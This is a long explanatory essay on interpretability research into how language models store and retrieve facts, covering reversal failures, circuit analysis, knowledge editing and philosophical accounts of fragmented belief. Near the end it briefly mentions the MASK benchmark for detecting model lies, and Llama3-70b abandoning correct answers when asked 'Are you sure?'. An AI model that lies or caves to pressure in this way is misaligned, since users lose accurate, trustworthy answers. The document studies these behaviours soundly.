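| Facts | Masked language modelling | Blanked copy, then full fact | Source never blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-symbol facts, "A > B" | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons, "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
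| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models with standard training scored close to zero on all of these. A fourth dataset, a hierarchy of 110 invented categories, was not suited to the test in the last column.

For the two language datasets, the second and third columns are not a fair comparison of training objectives because the models differ in size. The masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-3 4B, which is more than ten times as large. For the three-symbol facts, the researchers trained small models from scratch.

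The claim that a model has to predict the source in training is based on the last column. The condition is slightly stricter for the model that reads a blanked copy first, which has to predict A when the copy doesn't show A. This model always predicts A, because the full fact always contains A, but it can just repeat A if the copy shows it.

But a model that never has to fill in a source gets no practice at reversed questions, so its 0% doesn't show that each fact needs its own reversed training. The baseline is better evidence for that. The three-symbol dataset had 20,000 facts, from 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and 19,800 of them appeared in both directions. A standard model could practise on all of those and still failed on the other 200.

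Another test shows that a model can fail to learn to produce words that it only reads. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on forward facts, sometimes blanking out A and the relation but never B. The model used B to predict A throughout training, but when given "A > _", the same fact in the same order, it never answered B. They point out that developers often train chat models to predict only the answers to questions. Trained this way on "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", a model would practise producing "the Boardwalk" but not "Oasis".

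The repaired models had learned more than an association between A and B. A model with only that association would have answered A in the incorrect frame "B > _", and the repaired models never did. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by behaviour, one could call this latent learning, and that whether the model uses separate memories is then a debate about implementation.

To investigate the implementation, they recorded the activity inside the MLP blocks at the point where the model had to give its answer. In terms of the formula above, this activity is the list of how strongly each key responds. They compared two such lists, u and w, by cosine distance:

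distance = 1 − (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

The distance is 0 if the same keys respond in the same proportions, and 1 if the two lists are orthogonal. If "A > B" and "B < A" used the same entry, we would expect them to be closer than two unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reversed versions were far apart under both objectives.

The states for a fact and its reverse could be far apart but still separated by the same fixed step for every fact. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for its forward version, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear probe to tell which differences came from true reversals. For the model that reads a blanked copy first, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about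 the same source.

The paper interprets these results inconsistently. It concludes from the distances that facts about the same source cluster more strongly in the model that reads a blanked copy first, but from the probe that the masked model is more strongly organised around entities. The inference that a fact and its reverse are stored as two entries does not depend on which conclusion is right, since neither test found a close link between them.

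That inference has other weaknesses. The models are small, the distances come from 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link. The study also measured the states at the answer, when one is about to produce B and the other A, so they might differ even if the model had just used the same entry for both. The comparison with other facts partly accounts for this, because those pairs usually have different answers too. But in ordinary models the lookup seems to happen earlier, at the subject, where the study did not measure the states.

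### Checking whether a banana is yellow

In the experiment behind Batson's comparison of a model to a book, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red".

They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence that it did. The verdict depended on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. A head gives each earlier position a score, and a higher score generally means that it takes more information from there. Kamath and colleagues described the model's state at each position as a sum of features, patterns of activity that they label by what triggers them.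 The score then breaks up into contributions from pairs of features:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of fᵢᵀ W gⱼ + remainder

Here the f's are features at the colour word, the g's are features at "banana", and W contains the head's weights. In what the researchers call concordance heads, the pair yellow–banana raised the score and red–banana lowered it. These heads led to "Yes". Discordance heads, where the effects were reversed, led to "No".

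To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, which changed the answer to the original question from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention. They suggest that several things have to match before the model accepts a statement, but one clear mismatch may be enough to reject it. The same heads also appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using features for numbers that are five apart.

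The experiment does not support The Decoder's claim that Claude uses unconnected mechanisms to know a banana's colour and to confirm it. Both prompts asked Claude to judge a claim about the colour, and the researchers did not trace how it produces the word "yellow". The two sets of attention heads distinguish matches from mismatches, and both use features of the banana and of the colour. The MIT Technology Review article that The Decoder summarised is closer to the original research because it contrasts Claude's responses to correct and incorrect claims.

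We also don't know why yellow matches banana in these heads. The association could be in the heads' own weights, separate from whatever supplies "yellow" when the model answers in free text. Or an earlier layer could have added the banana's colour to its features, using the same stored fact that free-text answers use, so that the heads only have to compare colours. Kamath and colleagues write that more work is needed on what information the heads use.

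### The same sum, computed and checked

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced how four small open models produce arithmetic answers and how the same models check them. They gave the models word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether each solution was valid. For both producing and checking, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task.

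All four models could compute every sum in these problems correctly, but when judging a solution they mainly checked whether its two numbers agreed. When only one number was wrong, they judged between 59% and 99% of the problems correctly. When the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%.

The explanation seems to be that the model does the check before it has the right answer. The checking happened in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, without much harm to its accuracy on the other problems.

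So the check could use the computed answer if it was available early enough. This supports the unequal-access view for sums, because the model did not need a second way of working out 5 + 8. This explanation may not apply to stored facts, because if a model looks up the venue when it reads "Oasis", the information could be available early enough for a check in the middle layers.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to studying stored facts. It measures what share of the components a model uses for three kinds of judgement (grammar, logical entailment and similarity of meaning) also help verify factual claims. The share was much larger in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Gemma-3 family, disabling the shared components also damaged fill-in-the-blank recall more than disabling a random set of the same size did. This suggests that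 some model families separate recall from judgement more than others do. But the study compares recall with judgement in general, and neither it nor the banana and arithmetic studies trace how one model produces and checks the same stored fact.

### One lookup with several ways to answer

A model could retrieve the same stored fact for several kinds of question and vary only in how it turns that fact into an answer. Fierro and colleagues found something like this across languages in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, three multilingual models with 3.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took each model's state at the end of an English prompt and inserted it at the same point in a prompt in another language.

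Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish one is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). When a middle-layer state from the English prompt was inserted while the model processed the Spanish one, XGLM and EuroLLM often gave the equivalent of "París", the Spanish spelling of Paris. The inserted state changed the relation from official language to capital, but the answer was still in Spanish. Now suppose that both prompts ask for a capital, the English one for France's and the Spanish one for the United Kingdom's. When the inserted state came from slightly later layers, the models often gave the equivalent of "London", which answers the Spanish question in English.

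So the state at the end of the prompt first contains what to look up, then also the language to answer in, and only later the answer. A state formed in English could extract the right fact for a country named in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but the extraction of the answer is language-specific. mT5 also often gave answers of the "London" kind but rarely of the "París" kind, so they could not tell whether it separates relation and language in the same way.

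The study used only facts that a model could already complete correctly in the language being tested. For EuroLLM, that was 2,332 facts in English but only 779 in Vietnamese and 308 in Korean. The study therefore didn't test whether a fact that the model can complete only in English has a usable entry for Korean. Every question also gave the subject and asked for the object, which was always a name.

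The model might answer a yes/no question in a similar way, by looking up the venue as it would in free text and then comparing it with the candidate. Several formats may also share part of the readout. Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three options when asked what year the Second World War ended. A "correct answer" feature became active at 1945, and attention heads then carried the letter B from that option to the reply. When the researchers weakened this feature at 1945 and added it to another option, the model changed its choice. They also found "correct answer" features in the banana example, but didn't establish that the two formats use the same ones.

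### Different circuits for the same computation

Finding different circuits for producing and checking a fact does not show that the model stores the fact twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a copying task. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to copy tokens from earlier in the prompt. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model has to continue with D. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They ran three searches per condition and model, which gave them 75 circuits.

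The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. But connections found only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the others, and the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Even repeated searches with the same band found different circuits. Makou and colleagues explain that a model often has several routes that can do the same work, and the search algorithm selects only some of them.

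To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying an answer from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected a difference in function as well as in structure. This control is close to the distinction between facts in context and facts in weights. But the study does not examine differences between token positions or within a component, so it could miss separate entries for a fact inside one MLP block.

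The opposite mistake is also possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They measure how well a circuit C reproduces the full model G by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. A circuit for the boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two tasks in one dataset, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 and 0.70. Someone who saw only this circuit could easily think that the model handles both tasks the same way.

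Rai and colleagues then compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. They tested whether each circuit also worked on the other variant, and measured overlap as the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in either.

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, both do | 43 | 0.54 |
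| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap alone could not have separated the first two groups. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, while Rai and colleagues changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter, so their findings about how often different circuits mean different mechanisms do not necessarily conflict. On copying, the task closest to the one in the Pythia study, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs worked in both directions.

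Researchers can't simply run the circuit for producing a fact on the task of checking it, or the reverse, because one circuit has to output "Boardwalk" and the other "yes". They would have to swap only the parts that come before the readout.

### Editing a fact through one question

Knowledge editing offers a way to change that part. An editing method alters a few weights so that a model gives a new answer to one prompt, and researchers can then ask about the same fact in other formats. Meng and colleagues developed such a method from their work on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In simplified form, let k* be the keys' response to the edited prompt, W the matrix that contains the values, and v* the new output. The edit is

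W′ = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

For any other question, with key response k, the output changes by

s · (v* − W k*), where s = (k* · k) / (k* · k*)

The edited prompt has s = 1 and receives the full change. Suppose that we edit a model to say that Oasis first played at the Haçienda. A yes/no question that names Oasis might have s = 0.8, and so receive most of the change. A question that asks which band first played at the Haçienda might have s close to 0 and receive almost none. (These values are invented, and the actual method includes a correction to protect other facts.)

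If a model fails the reversed question after such an edit, that is little evidence about how it originally stored the fact, because the edit wrote the new fact in only one direction. Asking about the old fact is more informative. If the model now answers that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, but still answers "Oasis" when asked who first played at the Boardwalk, then its reversed answer does not depend on the weights that the edit changed. If the reversed answer disappears too, the two questions probably depend on some of the same weights.

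Several benchmarks test edited facts in other formats. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduces a benchmark that asks about the edited fact in the reverse direction. It uses both free-text questions and judgements when the reversed relation has only one answer. A band's first venue doesn't qualify, because other bands may have started at the same venue. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tests three models with reworded, multiple-choice and reversed questions, and with yes/no questions, some with "yes" as the right answer and some with "no". *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) adds questions that reach the edited fact through a related one, or that surround it with distracting text.

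These tests mostly measure how far an edit spreads, which depends on the editing method as well as the model. An edit could miss part of a fact even if the model has only one entry for it. In the multilingual models, MLP blocks in the later layers also helped extract the answer, so Fierro and colleagues recommend editing those blocks as well as the early ones.

### An experiment that could decide

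To test whether different questions reach one stored entry or several, researchers need to change only the fact, without using an editing method aimed at a particular question. They could train two copies of the same model on identical text in the same order, except for two invented facts. In the first copy's text, band P first played at club A and band Q at club B. In the second copy's text, the clubs are swapped. The same names appear equally often in both texts, and every question, direct or reversed, has one right answer for each copy. Training would continue until both copies answered correctly in free text and in yes/no format.

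The researchers would then transplant weights from the second copy into the first, one MLP block or group of attention heads at a time. After each transplant, they would measure how far the answers about band P had moved towards club B:

F = log [ P(club B) / P(club A) ] in free text

V = log-odds of "yes" to club B − log-odds of "yes" to club A

The subtraction in V cancels a constant bias towards "yes", as in Pasternak's comparison. Suppose both formats use the same entry, and let x be the strength of its link to club B relative to club A. Then F and V depend only on x, and both rise with it. They may rise at different rates, because recognition could need a weaker link than recall. If we plot F against V for all the transplants, the points should still lie on one rising curve, apart from noise.

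If the model stores the fact in separate entries, points could fall away from any such curve. One transplant could make the model write "club B" in free text while its verdicts still favoured club A, and another could do the opposite. This is the double dissociation that studies of human memory looked for, but with hundreds of facts instead of a single patient. A third measure, for the question of which band first played at club A, would test in the same way whether the two directions of the fact share an entry.

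A transplant could disturb how the model produces a "yes" without changing what it has stored. Its answers about other facts should then change too, so as a control the researchers would also test facts that are the same in both copies and discard any transplant that changes the answers about them.

Backup routes are harder to deal with. In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10% of a model's attention heads to change its answer, and they suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop working. When they froze the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Transplants would therefore have to include combinations of blocks. The whole procedure would also need repeating with different facts and training runs, because one search can find a route that another misses.

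The result might also fall between the two views. If free text and verdicts use many but not all of the same weights, most transplants would shift both answers and a few would shift only one. The distance of the points from a single curve would then measure how much the two formats share, which is more useful than knowing only whether the fact is stored once or twice.

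## What inconsistent answers show about belief and a single subject

People can also have information they can use for one task but not another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in "mt". The puzzle usually takes some thought, even for people who can spell "dreamt". If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might well have said they already knew that.

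In another of their examples, someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, and he immediately says that she is the person in apartment 23-H. But when asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with the name. This is very close to the reversal curse. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we would expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we would expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of someone's mind has to specify which information is available for which task. They propose an access table, which lists the situations a person might face and the information they can use immediately in each.

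The proposal develops an idea from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who argued in the 1980s that one person can have several belief states at once, each guiding different actions. In an example based on Lewis's work, Andy acts as if Charing Cross Road in London runs east–west whenever he arrives on foot, and as if it runs north–south whenever he arrives by train. Each of his mental maps is consistent, but no single map fits everything he does. Philosophers call such beliefs fragmented. Andy can hold contradictory beliefs and still find his way around because he rarely uses both maps at once.

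### Two ways to half know a name

A model that writes "the Boardwalk" in free text and then answers "no" when the user proposes the Boardwalk is in a similar state. Saying that the model is confused, or that it half knows the fact, isn't enough to predict which answer it will give in each format. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness picks beardless men but describes a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, but we can't predict from that which men each will pick.

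The invented celebrities in the experiment by Lin and colleagues are a close parallel. The models learned some facts from sentences that began with the celebrity's name and others from sentences that began with the description. Here is a simple access table for both kinds of fact.

| What the question contains | Facts learned name first | Facts learned description first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The description | Almost never the right name (0–4%) | Usually the right name (85–94%) |
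| The description and four names | Usually the right name (65–78%) | No better than a guess (22–31%) |

The models half know both kinds of fact, but they fail opposite questions.

An access table doesn't specify how information becomes available, so the table above is compatible with both the separate-entries view and the unequal-access view. To illustrate this, Elga and Rayo borrow the example of a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand.

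A table can also be too detailed. If every wording of a question had its own row, the table would only list what the model did. One row per format and direction is probably enough for short factual questions, since Hua and colleagues found that 88% of them got the same grade under all twelve wordings. Only about half of expert-level science questions did, so a short table would miss much of what the models do on those.

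### What would count as a belief

Whether a model with such a table believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk depends on what a belief is. One simple rule is that a single row is enough. Lewis tentatively accepted a rule like this for knowledge, where a person knows something if any one of their "compartments" knows it. If we applied the rule to belief, a model that writes "the Boardwalk" and then rejects it would believe both that Oasis first played there and that they didn't.

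Elga and Rayo reject this rule in favor of an approach based on the work of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. He associates a belief with a cluster of dispositions, the ways people would expect someone with that belief to act and react. We can then attribute the belief to someone whose access table predicts enough of these dispositions. The model has some of them and lacks others, so it is a case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. On this view, we don't have to find out which of the model's two answers is its real belief, because a full description of what the model tends to do leaves nothing further to discover.

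Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. They argue that behaviour is weak evidence about a system that mostly just outputs text and may not care about winning a bet, while researchers can read and alter all of its internal states. What they want to find is an internal tag that marks a statement as true or false. They set four standards for such a tag, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

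- Accuracy: the tag is right about most of the settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: the tags obey logic, and rewording a statement doesn't change its tag. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one.
- Uniformity: researchers can read the tag in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the tag when it works out what to write.

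Answers that change with the format show a failure of coherence only if the model's tag for a statement also changes. A model could tag both "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "the band that first played at the Boardwalk was Oasis" as true and still be unable to produce "Oasis" when given only the venue, because an open question doesn't contain a complete statement to tag. If a model tags a statement as false but says "yes" because of acceptance bias, it fails the standard of use rather than coherence.

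Apparent incoherence can also come from the method used to read truth from a model's internal state. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the set included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had probably learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original statements. This fault in the probes doesn't show that the models had contradictory beliefs.

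Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four standards. The large models did well on accuracy. A model's behaviour reliably changed when its internal state was altered along the direction that a probe had found, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that worked across subjects. Large models therefore seem to have something like a truth tag, but their coherence, the standard most relevant to whether their answers fit together, was only moderate.

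### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

A third account treats a belief as whatever best explains and predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this account by checking whether a single number can predict a model's answers to many different prompts. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. For each case, they used 16 prompts to get different kinds of answer, such as a probability, a rating on a scale, a decision or a bet.

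The single number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that, for example, a patient has the disease. For a yes/no decision, the probability that the model says yes depends on z through

log-odds of "yes" = α + β · log-odds of z

where α and β belong to the prompt and are the same for all 500 cases. The simple form matters, because with a complicated enough formula one number could encode any behaviour at all. In a separate essay, Wilder makes the related point that any behaviour is rational given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A claim about what a model believes is therefore only informative alongside some standard of how a rational agent with that belief would act.

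Answers that seem to conflict can come from the same degree of belief, z. Suppose z is 0.6, which is a log-odds of about 0.41, and a decision prompt has α = −2 and β = 2. When asked for a probability, the model answers about 60%. When asked for a decision, its log-odds of "yes" are −2 + 2 × 0.41, or about −1.2, so it answers yes only 23% of the time. For this prompt, the model usually answers yes only when z is above 0.73. The "60% likely" and the "no" reflect the same degree of belief with different thresholds, though a user who sees both might think the model has changed its mind.

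For the most capable models, a single number for each case, z, predicted the answers well. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also did the reverse. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the formula remained accurate on a type of decision or a setting that had not been used to fit it. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

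This is good evidence that capable models can apply one estimate to many kinds of decision. But none of the 16 prompts required a model to recall a name, and each included the details of the case, such as the patient's data or the game transcript. The study therefore doesn't cover questions about facts stored only in a model's weights, which are the questions on which models contradict themselves most. Someone could accept that a model has a belief about whether a player is the werewolf and still doubt that it has one about where Oasis first played.

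The choice between these accounts matters for research on lying, because a false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore checks whether a model answers related questions consistently before attributing a belief to it, and reports that larger models pass these checks more often. Without this check, a researcher could mistake a failure of recall, or a bias towards "yes", for a lie.

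### Testing the comparison with a book

The Decoder reports that Josh Batson compares a language model to a book that says on page five that the best food is pizza and on page 17 that it is pasta. It makes no sense to ask which one the book really thinks is best, because a book has no opinions.

Batson is right that a model can contain two contradictory pieces of information that nothing has reconciled, but the comparison is inaccurate in several ways.

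Unlike a book, whose sentences are fixed, a model computes its answer when someone asks a question, often one that nobody has asked before. For example, Smolin and Wilder's models gave sixteen related answers about a patient whose details they had just been given. Changing a model can also affect its answers to other questions, whereas correcting one page of a book leaves the other pages unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent answers, it became more consistent on factual questions that the training had not covered.

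Unlike a book, a model can read its own answers. If a user pastes "the Boardwalk" and "No, it wasn't the Boardwalk" into one prompt, the model can point out that they conflict and choose between them. But it could do the same with anyone's sentences, because noticing a conflict requires only reading the sentences, not access to whatever produced them. The answer it settles on may not be well founded. In the "Are you sure?" test, Llama3-70b usually abandoned its original choice.

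A person who notices a contradiction in their own answers can usually remember how they resolved it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard language model has no memory from one session to the next, so a model that corrects a contradiction in one conversation may give the same two answers again in a later one. Developers can change this by training the model on the corrected answer or by giving it stored notes to read.

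Batson also said that Claude might "wander off" mid-conversation, leaving the user talking to something else. This concerns who is speaking more than the facts. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a belief could belong to the underlying model, to one running instance of it with a particular text in its context, or to a character the model is playing. To compare the first two, they let a model reason about a case, split the conversation into several independent branches, and measured how similar the beliefs in those branches were. They found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to an instance. If a model writes "the Boardwalk" in one conversation and rejects it in another, one could then say that two instances disagree, without saying that either contradicts itself.

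### Consistency, availability and experience

The question of whether a model is a single subject conflates at least three kinds of unity. Beliefs are consistent if they can all be true at once. Information is available across tasks if a system that can use it for one task can also use it for others. Experiences are unified if they belong to one overall experience, as when someone hears a song and sees the singer at the same moment. The philosopher Tim Bayne has written at length about the unity of experience.

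Inconsistent answers alone don't imply two subjects. Andy has two maps of London and the witness has two pictures of one criminal, but nobody concludes that either of them is two people. We count each of them as one person for many other reasons, such as a single body, a continuous memory and the ability to notice and correct the mistake. To argue that a model contains two subjects, we would need evidence of something like two lasting sets of goals or memories, each guiding its own actions, which is much more than a "no" that conflicts with an earlier "the Boardwalk".

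Consistency doesn't prove that there is one subject, either. Two strangers who learned geography from the same atlas may agree about every capital city. Two copies of a model on different computers will give identical answers to identical questions if the software always picks the most probable token, even though no information passes between them. If contradictions showed how many subjects there were, we would have to say that the fairly small amount of training that made Alpaca-30B more consistent had merged several subjects into one.

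The two copies also show that consistency doesn't require information to be available across tasks. Answers can also conflict when the information is available to every task. This would happen if a model used one stored entry for every question about Oasis, but that entry held two venues at nearly equal strength.

Unity of experience raises a further problem, because it presupposes that the system has experiences. Contradictory answers can't establish that, since a system without any experience can give them too, as two badly maintained databases often do.

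### Is a model like a split-brain patient?

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Elga and Rayo describe one such patient, taken from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The patient sees a picture of a chicken on the left and one of a shovel on the right. He says "a shovel" when asked what he sees, but picks the chicken when asked to hand over a toy that resembles what he sees.

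Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models have a "computational split-brain syndrome". Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. But it correctly described how to compare decimals in general when asked. GPT-4o behaved similarly. Zhang concludes that models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out.

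He gives three reasons this should happen. A model's representation of a token reflects all the contexts the token appeared in, so "9.11" carries associations from software versions as well as arithmetic. The MLP blocks can only approximate exact operations. And next-token training rewards a good description of a procedure and a plausible answer to a sum separately, without requiring the first to guide the second.

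These failures resemble those that Mancoridis and colleagues found when models misapplied concepts they could define. But one of Zhang's examples counts against a complete disconnection between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. While explaining the procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 happened to use the same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger than 9.11. So it could carry out the procedure when it wrote down the steps. Zhang acknowledges that written steps help, and cites a proof that they increase what a model of this type can compute, but he regards them as a workaround. That may be fair if the question is what a model can do in a single step. But the model's explanation can guide its calculation once the explanation is in context, and that matters when asking whether the model is a single subject.

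Zhang's evidence that the two pathways are geometrically separate relies on t-SNE, a method for plotting points from a space with thousands of dimensions in two dimensions. He acknowledges that such plots may miss relevant structure. Even a perfect plot would not show that the pathways are disconnected, because an explanation and a sum are different texts and we would expect different internal activity for them anyway. To show a disconnection, a researcher would have to change what the model represents about the procedure and find that its calculations stay the same.

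The claim that the syndrome will persist at any scale is also stronger than the evidence. Zhang's tests mainly used models from the LLaMA 2, Claude and GPT-4 families, without tools or explicit reasoning. Smolin and Wilder tested other tasks and found that more capable models gave answers that were more consistent with one another.

The medical comparison is also misleading. Nagel's patient gives two correct answers, each about the picture that one half of his brain received. Claude Sonnet 4 gave one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question. The same layers processed both prompts, and no connection between them had been severed. A better comparison might be with ordinary people who can do something but describe it wrongly. To turn right on a bicycle, a rider typically starts by steering left. Elga and Rayo point out that all competent cyclists do this, but most say the opposite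 when they explain how to turn. Zhang's models have the reverse problem. They describe the procedure correctly but get the result wrong. If the cyclist is one subject, a mismatch between describing and doing can't show that a model is two subjects.

### A shared workspace

Research on models' internal representations gives more direct evidence on availability. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models.

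They began with the words that a model is in a position to say. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the model's internal state in layer ℓ at token t, and h(final, t′) is its state in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first state would alter the second, and the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. Combined with the model's last step, which turns states into scores for tokens, this gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the internal state in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that they make up the J-space, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation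 in that activity.

Many tasks draw on it, even though it is small. In one test, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model processed questions about France, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the matching answer in 76, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. One change altered the answers to several different questions, which is another difference from Batson's book. The test doesn't show how the weights store facts about China, because the replacement changed which country the model looked up. Each fact about that country could still have one entry or several.

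Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers showed a model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages.

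The model's report of the passage's language agrees with its writing until this intervention makes them conflict. That conflict is closer to Nagel's patient than any of Zhang's examples. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the same information is available for all these tasks, but that only reporting it and reasoning flexibly with it depend on the J-space. Since the model still continued in Spanish after the intervention, it must also represent the passage's language in some other form. So information that a model has just read can exist in two forms that serve different tasks, even when its answers are consistent.

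The question can determine what enters the J-space. When a model had to continue a text with lines of a certain width, its line breaks were about right, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared while the model was reading the same text, and replacing them changed the answer. Elga and Rayo describe thinking of "dreamt" as information becoming accessible for a new purpose, and this experiment shows something comparable in a model. The comparison is limited because the line was in the prompt, while "dreamt" has to come from long-term memory.

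Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at or near its normal level. On TriviaQA, which requires free-text answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. This fits the idea that choosing an answer is less demanding than producing one, but the two tests cover different facts, so the format may not be the only cause. It is also unclear which tasks depend on the J-space. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

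A workspace of this kind can make information available across tasks only within one conversation. The J-space consists of activity that the model computes from the text it is given, so two users talking to Claude at the same time share its weights but not the contents of its J-space. When a model gives conflicting answers in two conversations, there is no common workspace where the answers could be brought together.

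Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience. They also note that global workspace theory relies on signals circulating repeatedly between brain regions, while a language model passes information through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with Anthropic before the report was final, and some of the changes to the report were made in response to their questions.

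In one experiment, researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, and its language became detached and mechanical. The same happened when they asked it to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore supports vivid descriptions of experience whether they are about the model or an imagined person, and such descriptions are poor evidence that the model has experiences of its own, let alone unified ones.
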